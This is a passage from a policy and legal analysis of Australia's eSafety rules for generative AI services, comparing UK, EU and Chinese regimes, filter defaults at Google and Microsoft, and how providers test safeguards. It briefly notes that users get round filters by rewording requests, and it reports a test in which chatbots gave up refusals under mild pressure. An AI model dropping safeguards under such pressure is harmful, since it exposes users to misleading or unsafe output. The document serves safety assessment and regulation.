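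Many chatbots run on another company's model, so the chatbot's provider may not control updates to the model or get much warning of them. Section 24(2) applies when "the provider of the service" makes the change, and the chatbot's provider could argue that its supplier made it. That argument is weaker if the provider chose automatic updates when it could have stayed on a fixed version. The supplier's model service is an enterprise service, so section 24(2) does not cover it, but section 7(5) still requires the supplier to assess a material change to the service unless the change will not increase the risk. Neither section expressly requires the supplier to share the results with its customers.

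Whether a rewritten system prompt is a material change depends on what the provider rewrites. An edit that makes the chatbot more concise is not material on any sensible reading. Deleting an instruction never to sexualise people in photographs may remove only one sentence, but it could alter the output a great deal. The narrower test, based on the size of the change, would treat the two edits alike. Under section 33, the provider might have to notify eSafety of the deletion if the instruction counts as a "feature", though the provider may argue that an instruction to a model is not a feature of the service.

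The fourth change is to loosen a filter because too many users complain about wrongful refusals. Suppose the provider replaces filter B with filter A from the earlier example, which quadruples harmful outputs but greatly reduces wrongful refusals. This looks like a material change because it weakens a control that the last risk assessment relied on. Section 24(2) would not necessarily forbid it. The provider could conclude that filter A is more appropriate overall, or keep filter B for requests involving photographs of people and use filter A for the rest.

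If the provider had earlier chosen filter B under section 24(2), the words "at all times" require it to keep that filter. Dropping filter B would breach this duty whether or not the replacement is a material change, so the provider cannot avoid a new assessment by calling the replacement minor. The same applies to deleting a system prompt instruction that the provider had chosen as a safeguard. The first assessment therefore makes later reductions in safety harder, but only for features that the provider chose and recorded.

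The fifth change is a new persona, a flirtatious character that remembers the user and sends affectionate messages. It may consist of a name, a picture and a new system prompt, but its effect on how people use the service could be much larger than that technical change. It changes the chatbot's purpose for those who choose it and may attract younger users, and section 8 lists both purpose and users' ages. The DIS Standard would apply most clearly if the persona made sexual role-play involving children more likely. The Class 2 Code covers sexual or self-harm conversations with teenagers, but its measure 10.17 applies only if the service is Tier 1 for that material. If users write the personas, the change that the provider has to assess is the tool for making them, rather than each persona.

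These cases treat each change separately, but providers often change a service in small steps. A provider could loosen a filter slightly every week for ten weeks without any single change being material, even though making the same total change at once would have required an assessment. The DIS Standard has no express rule on cumulative changes. A provider would solve this problem by comparing each version with the last one it assessed instead of with the previous week's.

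Section 24(2) has no exception for changes that reduce risk, so a provider would have to do an assessment before tightening a filter if the change were large enough. But if users discover a way to generate abuse images, the provider should block it at once. In an emergency like this, a brief assessment before the fix and a fuller one afterwards would serve the object of the DIS Standard better than a delay.

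Section 24(2) also does not apply when the risk rises without the provider changing the service, for example because a new way around the filters spreads online. The provider of a high impact generative AI service should notice this through its regular testing, but the provider of a Tier 2 chatbot has no equivalent testing duty.

### Duties to assess and duties to adopt

A provider that only has a duty to assess a risk can comply by investigating and documenting it thoroughly, even if it then launches the product unchanged. A duty to adopt safeguards requires the provider to act on the risk, so in a dispute the regulator can also check the product for those safeguards.

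Section 7(5) mainly requires an assessment, although a worse result can move the service into a tier with more duties. Section 24(2) requires the provider to carry out an assessment and adopt the features that the assessment identifies as best. Measure 10.17 also requires both steps, but ties the features less closely to the assessment. Separately, under its Basic Online Safety Expectations, the Australian government expects providers to take reasonable steps to consider safety throughout the life of a generative AI feature. These expectations apply whether or not there is a material change, but they are less specific about what a provider must do before one.

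The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 separates the duty to assess a change from the duty to reduce risk. Section 9 requires a provider to carry out a further illegal content risk assessment before making "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation", and section 11 has a parallel rule for services that children are likely to use. Section 10 requires providers to use proportionate measures to reduce the risk from illegal content, whether or not they are planning a change. The assessment of a change informs the choice of those measures. Providers can comply by adopting the measures in codes of practice from Ofcom, the regulator, so they do not have to search for the most effective features each time.

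Ofcom's risk assessment guidance also gives more detail than eSafety's 2024 guidance on which changes count. Ofcom tells providers to consider, among other things, whether a change affects a large share of users or a vulnerable group such as children, and whether it makes existing safety measures less effective. Under this guidance, loosening a filter or giving a chatbot a persona that appeals to teenagers could be significant even if it takes little engineering. The main weakness for generative AI is the scope of these duties, which, as passed in 2023, cover search services and services where users can encounter each other's content. A chatbot that only talks to one user at a time and does not search the web could fall outside them.

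In the European Union, Article 34 of the Digital Services Act sets a higher threshold. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. They must assess systemic risks every year, and also before deploying functions likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. A major platform might therefore have to assess an image generator before adding it, but Article 34 would not apply to a small nudify app, however dangerous its next feature was. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks before deploying functions of the chatbot Grok.

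In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published more targeted draft rules, which cover AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would require a provider to carry out a security assessment when it launches or adds such functions, and when new technology significantly changes the service. The provider would have to send the report to the provincial regulator, whereas an Australian provider hands over its section 24(2) assessment only if eSafety asks. Providers would also have to adopt safety measures, designing and introducing them together with the functions they protect. The rules are aimed at functions like the new persona in the fifth example, not at ordinary image editors.

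Unlike the other rules, section 24(2) requires the best available features instead of reasonable or proportionate ones, although proportionality still affects what counts as "appropriate". It also applies to much smaller services than Article 34 does. Its weakness is that it doesn't define a "material" change. British providers have a regulator's list of signs that a change is significant, while Australian providers must infer what "material" means from the DIS Standard and its explanatory statement.

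The Australian government has also proposed a broader digital duty of care. The policy, which it announced in November 2024 and later consulted on as legislation, would require digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. This duty would not depend on whether a change was material, and it could apply when a provider knew of a new way round its filters and did nothing. But it would be less precise than section 24(2) about what a provider must do before a launch, since "reasonable steps" need not be the most effective ones.

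How such a duty would affect section 24(2) depends on the terms of the legislation. eSafety made the DIS Standard under section 145 of the Online Safety Act. If the legislation left that section in force, the DIS Standard could continue alongside the duty of care, and a provider planning a change would have to satisfy both. If the legislation repealed or replaced section 145, the DIS Standard would remain in force only as far as transitional provisions preserved it.

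## What makes a safeguard a default

After choosing a safety feature, a provider has to decide whether it starts on or off and who can change that. Strictly, a default is a setting's state before anyone changes it, so a safeguard that nobody can change has no default. In practice, people use the term "default" for at least four arrangements.

### Four arrangements

An image service might have a filter that stops it from producing nudity. The provider could make the filter a fixed control, which users cannot switch off. It could turn the filter on and let users switch it off, or leave it off and let users switch it on. If the provider sells access to its model, it could also let each business customer choose whether the filter is on in its own app.

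| Arrangement | Who can change it | Who bears the main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed control | The provider | Legitimate users, who have no remedy if the filter wrongly blocks them |
| On, but users can switch it off | Each user | Anyone harmed by what a user makes without the filter |
| Off, but users can switch it on | Each user | People who do not know the filter exists, and anyone harmed by unfiltered output |
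| The business customer chooses | The business | The business's users and anyone their output harms |

The person who can turn a filter off is often not the person it protects. If users can turn off the nudity filter, someone who wants to make a nude image from a stranger's photograph can disable it, and the stranger bears the consequences. Letting users turn a filter off is much easier to defend when it blocks violent fiction that only they will read.

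The same filter can also belong in different rows for different people. If a business customer can adjust a filter but its app's users cannot, the filter is a default for the business and a fixed control for those users. "Fixed" describes who can change the setting, not how well the filter works. Users may still get round a fixed control by rewording a request or, with an open-weight model, by running the model themselves.

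### Whether "at all times" allows an off switch

Section 24(2) of the DIS Standard refers to "features and settings" and does not mention defaults. A safeguard that users can disable is harder to reconcile with the section's "at all times" requirement than a fixed control is.

On a strict reading, a filter that a user has switched off is no longer part of the service for that user, so the provider is in breach until it is back on. A provider that chose a filter as its most effective safeguard would then have to prevent users from switching it off.

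The contrary reading relies on the word "settings". A setting normally has more than one position, and the drafters could have written only "features" if they had meant to rule out anything adjustable. On this reading, the provider could choose an arrangement such as a filter that is on by default and that only verified adults can turn off. The service would incorporate that arrangement at all times, even while some adults had the filter off, but the provider could not quietly change the default to off.

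The second reading fits the words better, but it gives providers only limited freedom. The arrangement must still be the most appropriate and effective one, and an off switch is hard to justify on that basis if the people most likely to use it are seeking class 1A or 1B material. High impact generative AI services have even less freedom because section 22 imposes a separate duty on them. The two readings differ most for filters that also catch lawful material, such as a violence filter that a crime novelist wants to loosen.

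Where a business customer sets the filter, the duty usually falls on the business, because section 24(2) does not cover the supplier's enterprise service. If the supplier offers a filter that is off by default, the business could add it by changing a few lines of code, so it should consider the filter before its next material change. Keeping the supplier's default settings would not be an adequate substitute for an assessment.

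### Measures 10.2 and 10.21 of the Class 2 Code

The February 2025 draft of the Class 2 Code uses the word "defaults" in the heading of measure 10.2, "Safety by design defaults". The measure covers high impact generative AI services that are Tier 2 for a kind of restricted material and gives their providers two ways to comply.

The provider can check users' ages and control access before they use the service or generate the material. The draft qualifies these checks with the words "where technically feasible and reasonably practicable". Alternatively, the provider can prevent the service from generating the material for anyone, but it must then also test its models regularly and promptly adjust them based on the results. This alternative closely follows the wording of section 22 of the DIS Standard.

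The measure is stricter than its heading suggests, because neither option is a default in the strict sense. The first makes access depend on age, and the second is a fixed control that the provider has to maintain. A filter that is on at first but that any user can turn off with one click would satisfy neither option, because a child could turn it off too.

Its second option is also slightly circular, because a service that prevented restricted output almost perfectly would leave the high impact category and no longer have to comply with measure 10.2. The measure matters most for services whose controls are good but let some restricted material through, so "prevent" can hardly mean blocking all of it.

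Measure 10.21 is much weaker on material that the service did not generate. It covers Tier 1 and Tier 2 generative services that also allow and give access to pornography or self-harm material. Their providers must let all users "opt-in at any time" to tools that may limit their exposure to it. In eSafety's copy of the draft, examples of these tools are filtering, blocking, blurring, stopping autoplay and covering material with warning notices, and providers must make information about the tools easy to find.

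These tools can be off until a user turns them on. That suits an adult who wants to avoid pornography and is willing to look through a menu. It does little for a child who is looking for pornography, or for someone who comes across self-harm material before finding the menu. A provider can turn the tools on by default, but the measure does not require it.

### Opposite defaults at Google and Microsoft

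Google and Microsoft both sell businesses access to AI models with adjustable filters. Google leaves these filters off by default and Microsoft turns them on.

Google's adjustable safety filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to *Safety settings*, its guide for developers who use Gemini through a programming interface (API). Developers can set each filter to block content with a high, at least medium, or at least low probability of being unsafe. Separate protections against core harms, including content that endangers children, are always on. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for app developers, also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these protections cover.

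Microsoft applies filters to the OpenAI models it offers on its Azure cloud service, except the speech model Whisper. By default, the filters block prompts and outputs of medium or high severity in four categories.

| | Gemini API | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Default for adjustable filters | Off | On, at medium severity |
| Categories | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, attempts to bypass filters | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, with a separate check for attempts to bypass safeguards |
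| What the threshold measures | How likely the content is to be unsafe | How severe the content is |
| Can the business change it? | Yes, apart from the fixed protections | Yes |

The two scales measure different things. Google warns that content with a low probability of being unsafe can still be severe. A probability filter on a lenient setting might therefore block a mild insult that it scores as very likely to be unsafe, but allow much worse content that it scores as less likely. Microsoft's scale avoids that problem, but its results depend on where the company sets the boundaries between severity levels. For example, Microsoft rates a plea for advice from someone struggling with thoughts of self-harm as low severity, which the default allows, and instructions for suicide as high severity. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for these four categories in only eight languages,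 so the same default may protect users less well in other languages.

With Google's default setting, "Off", developers also receive no ratings of the responses. The "Block none" setting still provides a rating for each response, which developers can use to run their own moderation. Developers who keep the default therefore lose a warning that their app may have a problem.

Google's default used to be stricter. In September 2024, the company stopped applying the filters automatically to new models. *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* explained that developers could then choose the configuration that suited them. Google now also argues that the models' "inherent safety" makes extra filters unnecessary for most uses. That may be right. A model that refuses well without a filter could produce less harmful output than a weaker model with one,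 so the default thresholds alone cannot show which platform is safer.

The case for Microsoft's approach is strongest for businesses that never think about the settings. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, reviewed six large AI developers in *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) and found that all offered content safety tools. It argued that these tools should be on by default and that developers should require them, because users remain vulnerable if a business can leave them off. An inattentive business also gets better feedback if the filter starts on, because customers complain when an app refuses ordinary requests, but the business may never hear about harmful output that a user wanted.

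A business that wants weaker protection can have it, since Microsoft describes all its safety policies as configurable. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* says that all customers can adjust the filters, separately for prompts and for outputs. But abuse monitoring is harder to change because a business has to explain why it wants to. In 2024 the Center for American Progress found that Microsoft was the only one of the six to review requests for modified abuse monitoring in advance, and that it considered them for only seven narrow uses.

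### One model, several defaults

The defaults can also depend on how someone reaches a model. According to an older version of Google's documentation, many models had a strict default for election-related content in Google AI Studio, the company's website for trying out its models, but not through the API. Microsoft filters at medium severity for Azure OpenAI's image models, but sets a stricter low threshold for image models that customers deploy from its wider catalogue by a different method.

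Documentation can make these differences hard to follow. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers Gemini on the company's cloud platform, lists "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Further down, its instructions for sending a request list the medium threshold as the default. The first statement is more specific and matches the API guide, so it is probably the current one. A developer who read only the second could wrongly believe that a filter was running.

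These differences became a public dispute before the American midterm elections in November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR, reports on a test of seven AI chatbots and search tools. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using questions that real voters ask. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

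Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. This is plausible because Anthropic gives Claude default instructions on its website, Claude.ai, while businesses that use the API write their own. IFPG answered that it had separately compared Claude's API and website responses and found them similar.

If that comparison was sound, inactive safeguards cannot explain much of Claude's error rate. But the comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot easily check it, and similar results could also mean that the website's safeguards were running but did not help with questions about deadlines. Researchers could test this better by putting the same questions to the same model through both routes on the same day and publishing both sets of answers. Wrong voting information also falls outside the Australian content classes,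 so the original test is more useful as a warning about access routes than as evidence about the harms those classes cover.

In its own test, NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. After NPR said the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini listed candidates within two or three prompts, though nobody had changed a setting. IFPG's researchers call these answers "leaky refusals". The answers show that a safeguard can be on by default and still fail under mild pressure.

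The test was small, and OpenAI objected that it deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives that objection some support. It analysed 250,000 conversations and found that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of the American ones. But this shows only that the failure was probably rare in ordinary use, and the safeguard still has to work when someone asks.

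### Do people keep defaults?

The usual argument for safe defaults is that most people never change them. In *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues combined 58 studies of choices made with and without a preselected option, with about 74,000 participants in total. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 35% without a default to more than 60% with one.

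Most studies found that defaults worked, but several found no significant effect and two found that people moved away from the preselected option. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. Defaults also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation, or as something they already had and would lose by switching.

The average may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. The best-known attempt to correct for this covers "nudges" in general, which are changes to how choices are presented that leave people's options open. Mertens and colleagues (2022) estimated an average effect of 0.43 across more than 200 studies. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and found a corrected average of 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes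 defaults, the corrected evidence was inconclusive. Some defaults clearly change behaviour, but 0.68 is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a new one.

The effect of a default is even harder to predict for people who want harmful output. Defaults work partly because changing them takes effort and people have no strong preference. Someone who wants a naked picture of a classmate has a strong preference and can switch off a filter in a settings menu in seconds. That person is also unlikely to treat the filter as a recommendation.

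Harmful requests may also come from very few people, so the share of users who keep a default, which studies usually measure, may not show how much harmful output it prevents. Suppose that 10 of a service's 1,000 users seek harmful pictures and make 50 each, and the other 990 get 50 in total by accident. The provider then turns on a filter that stops every harmful picture but that users can switch off. All 10 seekers switch it off, and so do 5% of the others. About 94% of users keep the default, but the number of harmful pictures falls by only 9%, from 550 to about 503. The same filter would have stopped all 550 if users could not switch it off.

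In the same example, the default filter removed nearly all the accidental pictures because the people who got them had no reason to turn it off. Defaults should therefore work best against harmful responses to innocuous prompts, and for children who are not looking for restricted material. They may also have a large effect on businesses, since a small team rushing to launch an app could easily leave a supplier's filters unchanged. However, the studies of defaults mostly concern individuals and do not measure how often software developers leave the filters unchanged.

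## How providers assess and choose safety features

A provider cannot use general studies of defaults to determine how well a particular filter will work on its own service. Before making a material change, a provider covered by section 24(2) must determine this itself, compare the alternatives and choose the "most appropriate and effective" features.

### The factors in section 11

Under section 11 of eSafety's DIS Standard, one factor in whether a feature is appropriate is how far it would achieve the standard's object, which includes ensuring that providers "manage effectively" the risks from class 1A and 1B material. A feature that does not work therefore cannot be appropriate. The word "effective" in section 24(2) probably also means that providers should consider how well a feature works on their own service. For example, a filter that performs well on English prompts may be a poor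 choice for a service whose users mostly write in Vietnamese.

Another factor is proportionality, which depends partly on the service's scale and reach. Larger services usually warrant stronger safeguards, because a filter that misses one harmful request in a hundred lets through far more material on a service with millions of users than on one with a few thousand. But a small user base does not automatically justify weaker safeguards, since a nudify app with 5,000 users may pose more risk than a recipe chatbot with five million.

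Under section 11, a provider responding to people who break the terms of use also considers how serious the material is and how far its response "will or may reasonably be expected to" reduce the risk. This wording applies only to breaches, but it suggests a sensible standard of proof for section 24(2) as well. Before a launch, nobody knows how a feature will perform with real users, so a provider can show at most a reasonable expectation based on tests.

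### Features to consider at each stage

The eSafety Commissioner comes closest to describing an effective set of safeguards in saying that matching tools and classifiers work best when used across training data, prompts and outputs. A provider that compared only two brands of prompt filter would miss most of the options. The table lists a wider range, drawn mainly from the DIS Standard, eSafety's guidance and Thorn's advice. Its last column shows what high impact generative AI services must do even if they plan no change.

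| Stage | Features and settings to consider | Existing duty for high impact generative AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Avoid risky sources, match files against known abuse images, keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content | Detect child sexual abuse material automatically |
| Model | Train refusals, stress-test the model and retrain it on the failures | Test regularly for child sexual exploitation and pro-terror output, then adjust the model |
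| Product design | Leave out a risky function, exclude photographs of people, release to a small group first | None specific |
| System prompt | Standing instructions on what to refuse | None specific |
| Prompts and uploads | Keyword lists, hash-matching, classifiers, stricter or looser thresholds | Detect child sexual abuse material automatically, and show warnings to people who seek it |
| Outputs | Classifiers, human review of uncertain cases, hidden marks that identify AI images | Detect child sexual abuse material automatically, and make AI output distinguishable |
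| Accounts | Sign-in, age checks, limits on repeated attempts, suspension | Close the accounts of repeat offenders and stop them from opening new ones |
| After release | User reports, appeals, logs, repeat tests | Investigate users' reports |

The duties on accounts and user reports also cover Tier 2 services, but the others do not.

Thorn's impact ratings give providers a rough order for testing safety features, but they cannot replace the tests. Its contributors rated clean training data, stress tests, detection in prompts and outputs, and user reporting as "significant". They rated written policies and a ban on abusive uses as only "incremental". Thorn also rates hidden marks in AI images as significant, because they help investigators tell whether the child in a picture is real and may need rescuing. The marks do not prevent anyone from making an image, so a provider should not count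 them towards a lower harmful output rate.

Some options suit one set of rules better than another. Age checks matter a great deal under the Class 2 Code but do little against class 1A material, because a service should not generate it for adults either. The choice of languages is also a safety setting. Thorn advises companies not to offer a service in languages where they cannot protect users, so a provider with an English-only classifier could launch a new tool in English first.

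### The English standards for education products

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) gives a more detailed list of what a filter should handle. It sets out safety standards for AI products sold to schools and colleges in England. The standards are guidance, and an Australian image service does not have to meet them. They may still be relevant, because section 8 of the DIS Standard requires a risk assessment to take account of safety by design guidance from foreign bodies, so far as it is relevant to the service.

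The department expects filters to work throughout a conversation and to catch prohibited content in images, in multiple languages, and in common misspellings and abbreviations. It also expects students to get the same protection on their own phones as on a school computer, and filtering to vary with age, risk and special educational needs. A provider could test each of these expectations, for example by making the same harmful request in the first message and the fortieth, misspelling it, and sending it through the phone app as well as the website.

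The standards also cover much more than filtering. Products should have default time limits, including hard limits that a student cannot bypass but a teacher can override by recording a reason. Tutoring products should give hints before full answers by default. Products should also monitor for signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm, spikes in night-time use or repeated refusals to end a session, and direct the student to human help.

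The first version of the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) allowed suppliers to build filtering into the product or rely on a separate filter that works on top of it. The 2026 version expects the product to include comprehensive filtering, so that a school buys a complete solution. This resembles section 24(2), which requires that the service itself "incorporates" the chosen features. It also makes it harder for a supplier and a school to each assume that the other has installed the filter.

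The list has two weaknesses as a model for other services. It requires products to "effectively and reliably" prevent access to harmful content but sets no pass mark or minimum number of tests, so a supplier could claim to meet it with little evidence. Some of its safeguards also depend on being used in a school. An alert about a student in distress goes to a named member of staff, but a public image service has nobody comparable to alert, and adults at home would have stronger grounds to object to such close monitoring.

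### A worked example

Suppose an image service receives 10 million requests a month, all from Australia, and plans to add a photo-editing tool. The provider expects 10,000 of the requests to be for prohibited material, all of which would succeed without filters. It is considering a prompt filter that misses 25% of prohibited requests and an output classifier that misses 15% of prohibited images. The prompt filter wrongly blocks 0.3% of lawful requests and the classifier another 0.2%, for a total of 0.5%.

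| Option | Harmful images that reach users each month | Lawful requests refused each month |
|---|---|---|
| No filters | 10,000 | 0 |
| Prompt filter only | 2,500 | 29,970 |
| Output classifier only | 1,500 | 19,980 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 375 | 49,950 |
| Both, if the prompt filter catches nothing the classifier misses | 1,500 | 49,950 |

With both the prompt filter and the image classifier in place, 2,500 prohibited requests get past the filter, and the classifier misses 15% of the resulting images, or 375. This assumes that the two miss cases independently, but the same cases may be hard for both. For example, a user might describe a 16-year-old without mentioning an age, and the image might show someone who could pass for 20. If the filter catches none of the cases that the classifier misses, all 1,500 of them reach users.

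The prompt filter's value depends on how much its misses overlap with the classifier's. Adding it to the classifier causes 29,970 more wrongful refusals a month. If the misses are independent, it also blocks 1,125 more harmful images, which is about 27 wrongful refusals for each additional image blocked. If the misses overlap completely, it blocks no additional harmful images.

Even then, the provider has a reason to use the prompt filter. The filter stops 7,500 prohibited requests before the model generates an image, while the classifier can act only on finished images. Section 24(2) covers the risk that users will generate class 1 material as well as the risk that they will access it, and an image that the service deletes a second later has arguably still been generated. This is a strong argument for stopping requests for child abuse images before the model acts on them.

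The provider can measure how much the two filters' misses overlap by testing the filters together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. Sending 3,000 prohibited prompts through the whole service should produce about 113 harmful images if the misses are independent and 450 if they overlap completely, a difference that chance could hardly explain.

The provider also needs a way to correct mistaken refusals, because the filters would wrongly block about 50,000 lawful requests a month and only about one block in six would be correct. The eSafety Commissioner notes that classifiers vary in accuracy on complex material, and recommends human review and a way for users to appeal. Reviewing nearly 60,000 blocks by hand every month would be expensive, so the provider might review only appeals and cases the classifier scores as uncertain.

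The provider must compare the two filters with changes to the tool itself to decide which option is "most appropriate and effective", and none of this proves that the filters are the right choice. It could launch without edits to clothing or bodies, or exclude photographs of people for the first few months. If one of these options cut the 375 images to almost none while blocking few legitimate edits, the provider would struggle to justify using only the filters.

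### What zero failures can show

Suppose the provider strengthens its safeguards, runs 3,000 new prohibited prompts and gets no harmful images. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the service fails on a proportion *p* of such prompts, its chance of passing all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with no failures at 95% confidence. For 3,000 tests, that rate is about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same rate.

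A failure rate of 0.1% would let through 10 of the 10,000 prohibited requests each month. To bring the upper limit down to one a month, the provider would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. A few hundred such tests are weak evidence that a risk is immaterial, because with 300 the limit is still about 1%, or 100 harmful images a month.

Even a large test can be useless if it uses the wrong kind of prompt. If the provider took its 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary requests, finding no harmful images would put the upper limit on harmful output at 0.1% of all requests. On this service that is 10,000 harmful images a month, as many as it would produce with no filters. Only one ordinary request in a thousand seeks prohibited material, so a service with no safeguards would pass about 5% of the time because the sample happened to contain no such requests.

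### Why a good result may not last or may not be real

Test prompts are rarely a fair sample of what users who want prohibited material will try, although the calculation treats them as one. Test writers tend to use known tricks, while users invent new ones and share those that work. Also, if 3,000 prompts consist of 30 ideas, each reworded 100 times, and the rewording makes no difference to the model, the provider has in effect run 30 tests, and the limit rises from 0.1% to almost 10%.

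Thorn recommends feeding the results of stress tests back into training, so that the next version is less able to produce harmful material from the same prompts. This is useful, but it makes those prompts a less reliable test of later versions. A model can learn to refuse 3,000 specific requests without getting much better at refusing new ones. Providers should keep some prompts out of training and write new ones for each assessment.

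The person or software that grades the outputs also makes mistakes. If the grader recognises only half of the harmful images, finding no failures in 3,000 tests puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If it wrongly labels 1% of harmless images as harmful, it would report about 30 failures in 3,000 tests even if every image was harmless.

The worst way to test a filter is to grade its output with the same classifier that does the filtering. Every image that reaches the user has already passed that classifier, so it will pass again and the test will find no failures. In the worked example, the provider would measure a harmful output rate of zero while 375 or more harmful images reached users every month. An independent classifier is better, and human reviewers are better still for borderline cases. But Thorn warns that reviewing abuse images can cause lasting trauma,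 so the provider also has to plan support for its reviewers.

A classifier's overall miss rate can hide a much higher miss rate for some groups. Thorn cautions that automated detectors may be more likely to find abuse images of children with light skin than of children with dark skin. Suppose 80% of the images in a test set show one group and 20% show another, and a classifier misses 10% of the first group's images and 35% of the second's. Its overall miss rate is 15%, the same as in the worked example, but it protects the second group far less. Providers should report results separately by group, language and kind of image.

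A test result applies only to the version tested. The Department for Education expects suppliers to test new versions and models before release. Thorn suggests that companies could repeat their stress tests with every minor feature change or only with major ones. A practical compromise is to run a short automated test before every change, and a full test if the short test's result has changed. Each assessment should record which model, instructions and thresholds the provider tested, so that people can later tell whether the result still applies.

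### Testing for images that are illegal to make

Asking an image service for child sexual abuse material is the obvious way to test whether it can produce it, but in many countries a tester who succeeds may have committed a crime. UK law prohibits making or possessing such images, including AI-generated ones, whatever the reason. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child abuse images online, explained in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* that testers risked an offence even if they created the images inadvertently.

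Developers have therefore used what the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, calls "indirect and imperfect methods". Thorn describes one in which the tester checks separately whether a model can make adult sexual images, including of a specific person, and whether it can make realistic pictures of children. A model that does both well, and is good at combining ideas it learned separately, may also be able to produce child sexual abuse images.

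This method gives some indication of what the model can do but very little evidence of whether the safeguards work. A model that can do both things might still have an excellent filter, but the tester cannot confirm that the filter catches the forbidden combination without trying it. A provider can test part of the system more safely by sending prompts to the prompt filter with the image model disconnected. Even this needs legal advice, because the DIS Standard's definition of child sexual exploitation material covers written descriptions as well as pictures.

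The conflict is greatest for high impact generative AI services in Australia. Section 22 requires their providers to test models regularly for the risk of this output, but this does not give testers permission to create illegal images. Thorn recommends stress tests "within the bounds of law" and tells companies to consult lawyers first.

In November 2025, the British government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* proposed letting ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. Since 29 June, it has allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, but it does not authorise anyone directly. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

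The defence can cover more than images of children. The Act's list of offences includes extreme pornography and the creation of fake intimate images of adults, so regulations could allow authorised testers to check whether a photo editor will undress an adult. The list has no terrorism offences, so the defence would not protect someone testing for illegal terrorist material. According to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), ministers could also permit organisations to possess "CSA image generators", models that offenders have optimised to make child abuse images. The same Act makes it a crime to possess or supply such a model, with a maximum sentence of five years.

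Direct tests should produce much better evidence than Thorn's indirect method, but few providers are likely to run them. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, so a small company would probably have to rely on tests by its model supplier or a charity, and those tests might not include the company's own filters. AISI is also helping to design the safeguards for testing, which include preventing leaks and protecting researchers' wellbeing. The British defence applies only to British offences, so a provider testing in Australia would still have to comply with Australian criminal law.

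Permission to test would not remove the other limits either. AISI accepts that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly when people can download the model, alter it and run it themselves. AISI's safety protocol with Thorn also lists reliable detection of abuse images in model outputs as an unsolved technical problem. Authorised testers would therefore face the same grader error as other testers.

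### Who sees the assessment

eSafety can demand the most recent section 24(2) assessment, but its power in section 31 is narrower than it may seem. It covers the assessment of possible features, and does not expressly mention the provider's decision about which ones to adopt. It also reaches only the latest assessment, so a provider that makes frequent changes may have replaced the one that eSafety most wants to read. The records that providers must keep should fill some of these gaps, and the eSafety Commissioner can require documents during an investigation.

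Since 22 December 2025, eSafety has been able to require a compliance report from a provider covered by section 24(2), up to once every 12 months. The provider normally has two months to respond and must confirm, with supporting evidence, that its measures are appropriate. High impact generative AI services must also state how much child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material they identified, and describe any limits on their ability to find class 1A and 1B material. A provider whose classifier works poorly in some languages should therefore disclose this. Tier 2 services do not have to report how much material they identified or the limits on their ability to find it.

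The eSafety Commissioner does not intend to routinely publish compliance reports, or to publish confidential information such as trade secrets, so the public will usually not see what the reports contain. But a court, a minister or a house of parliament can require eSafety to produce material, people can make freedom of information requests, and eSafety may refer publicly to a report's contents when it uses them in its regulatory work.

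Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the prompts that a filter misses would help offenders evade it. That reason is weaker for withholding the number of tests, the harmful output rate and the false refusal rate. Without those figures, a parent, researcher or business customer cannot tell a provider that ran 30,000 varied tests from one that ran 30. In its education standards for England, the Department for Education expects more openness from suppliers, who should make their policies and processes for AI safety decisions available and support claims about their products with "robust and transparent evidence".

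## Evidence from text models

Providers usually keep their own test results private, but developers and researchers have published comparable figures for text models. The most informative figures come from experiments that switch on one safeguard and change nothing else. Comparing two finished products is less useful because they differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell which difference made one safer.

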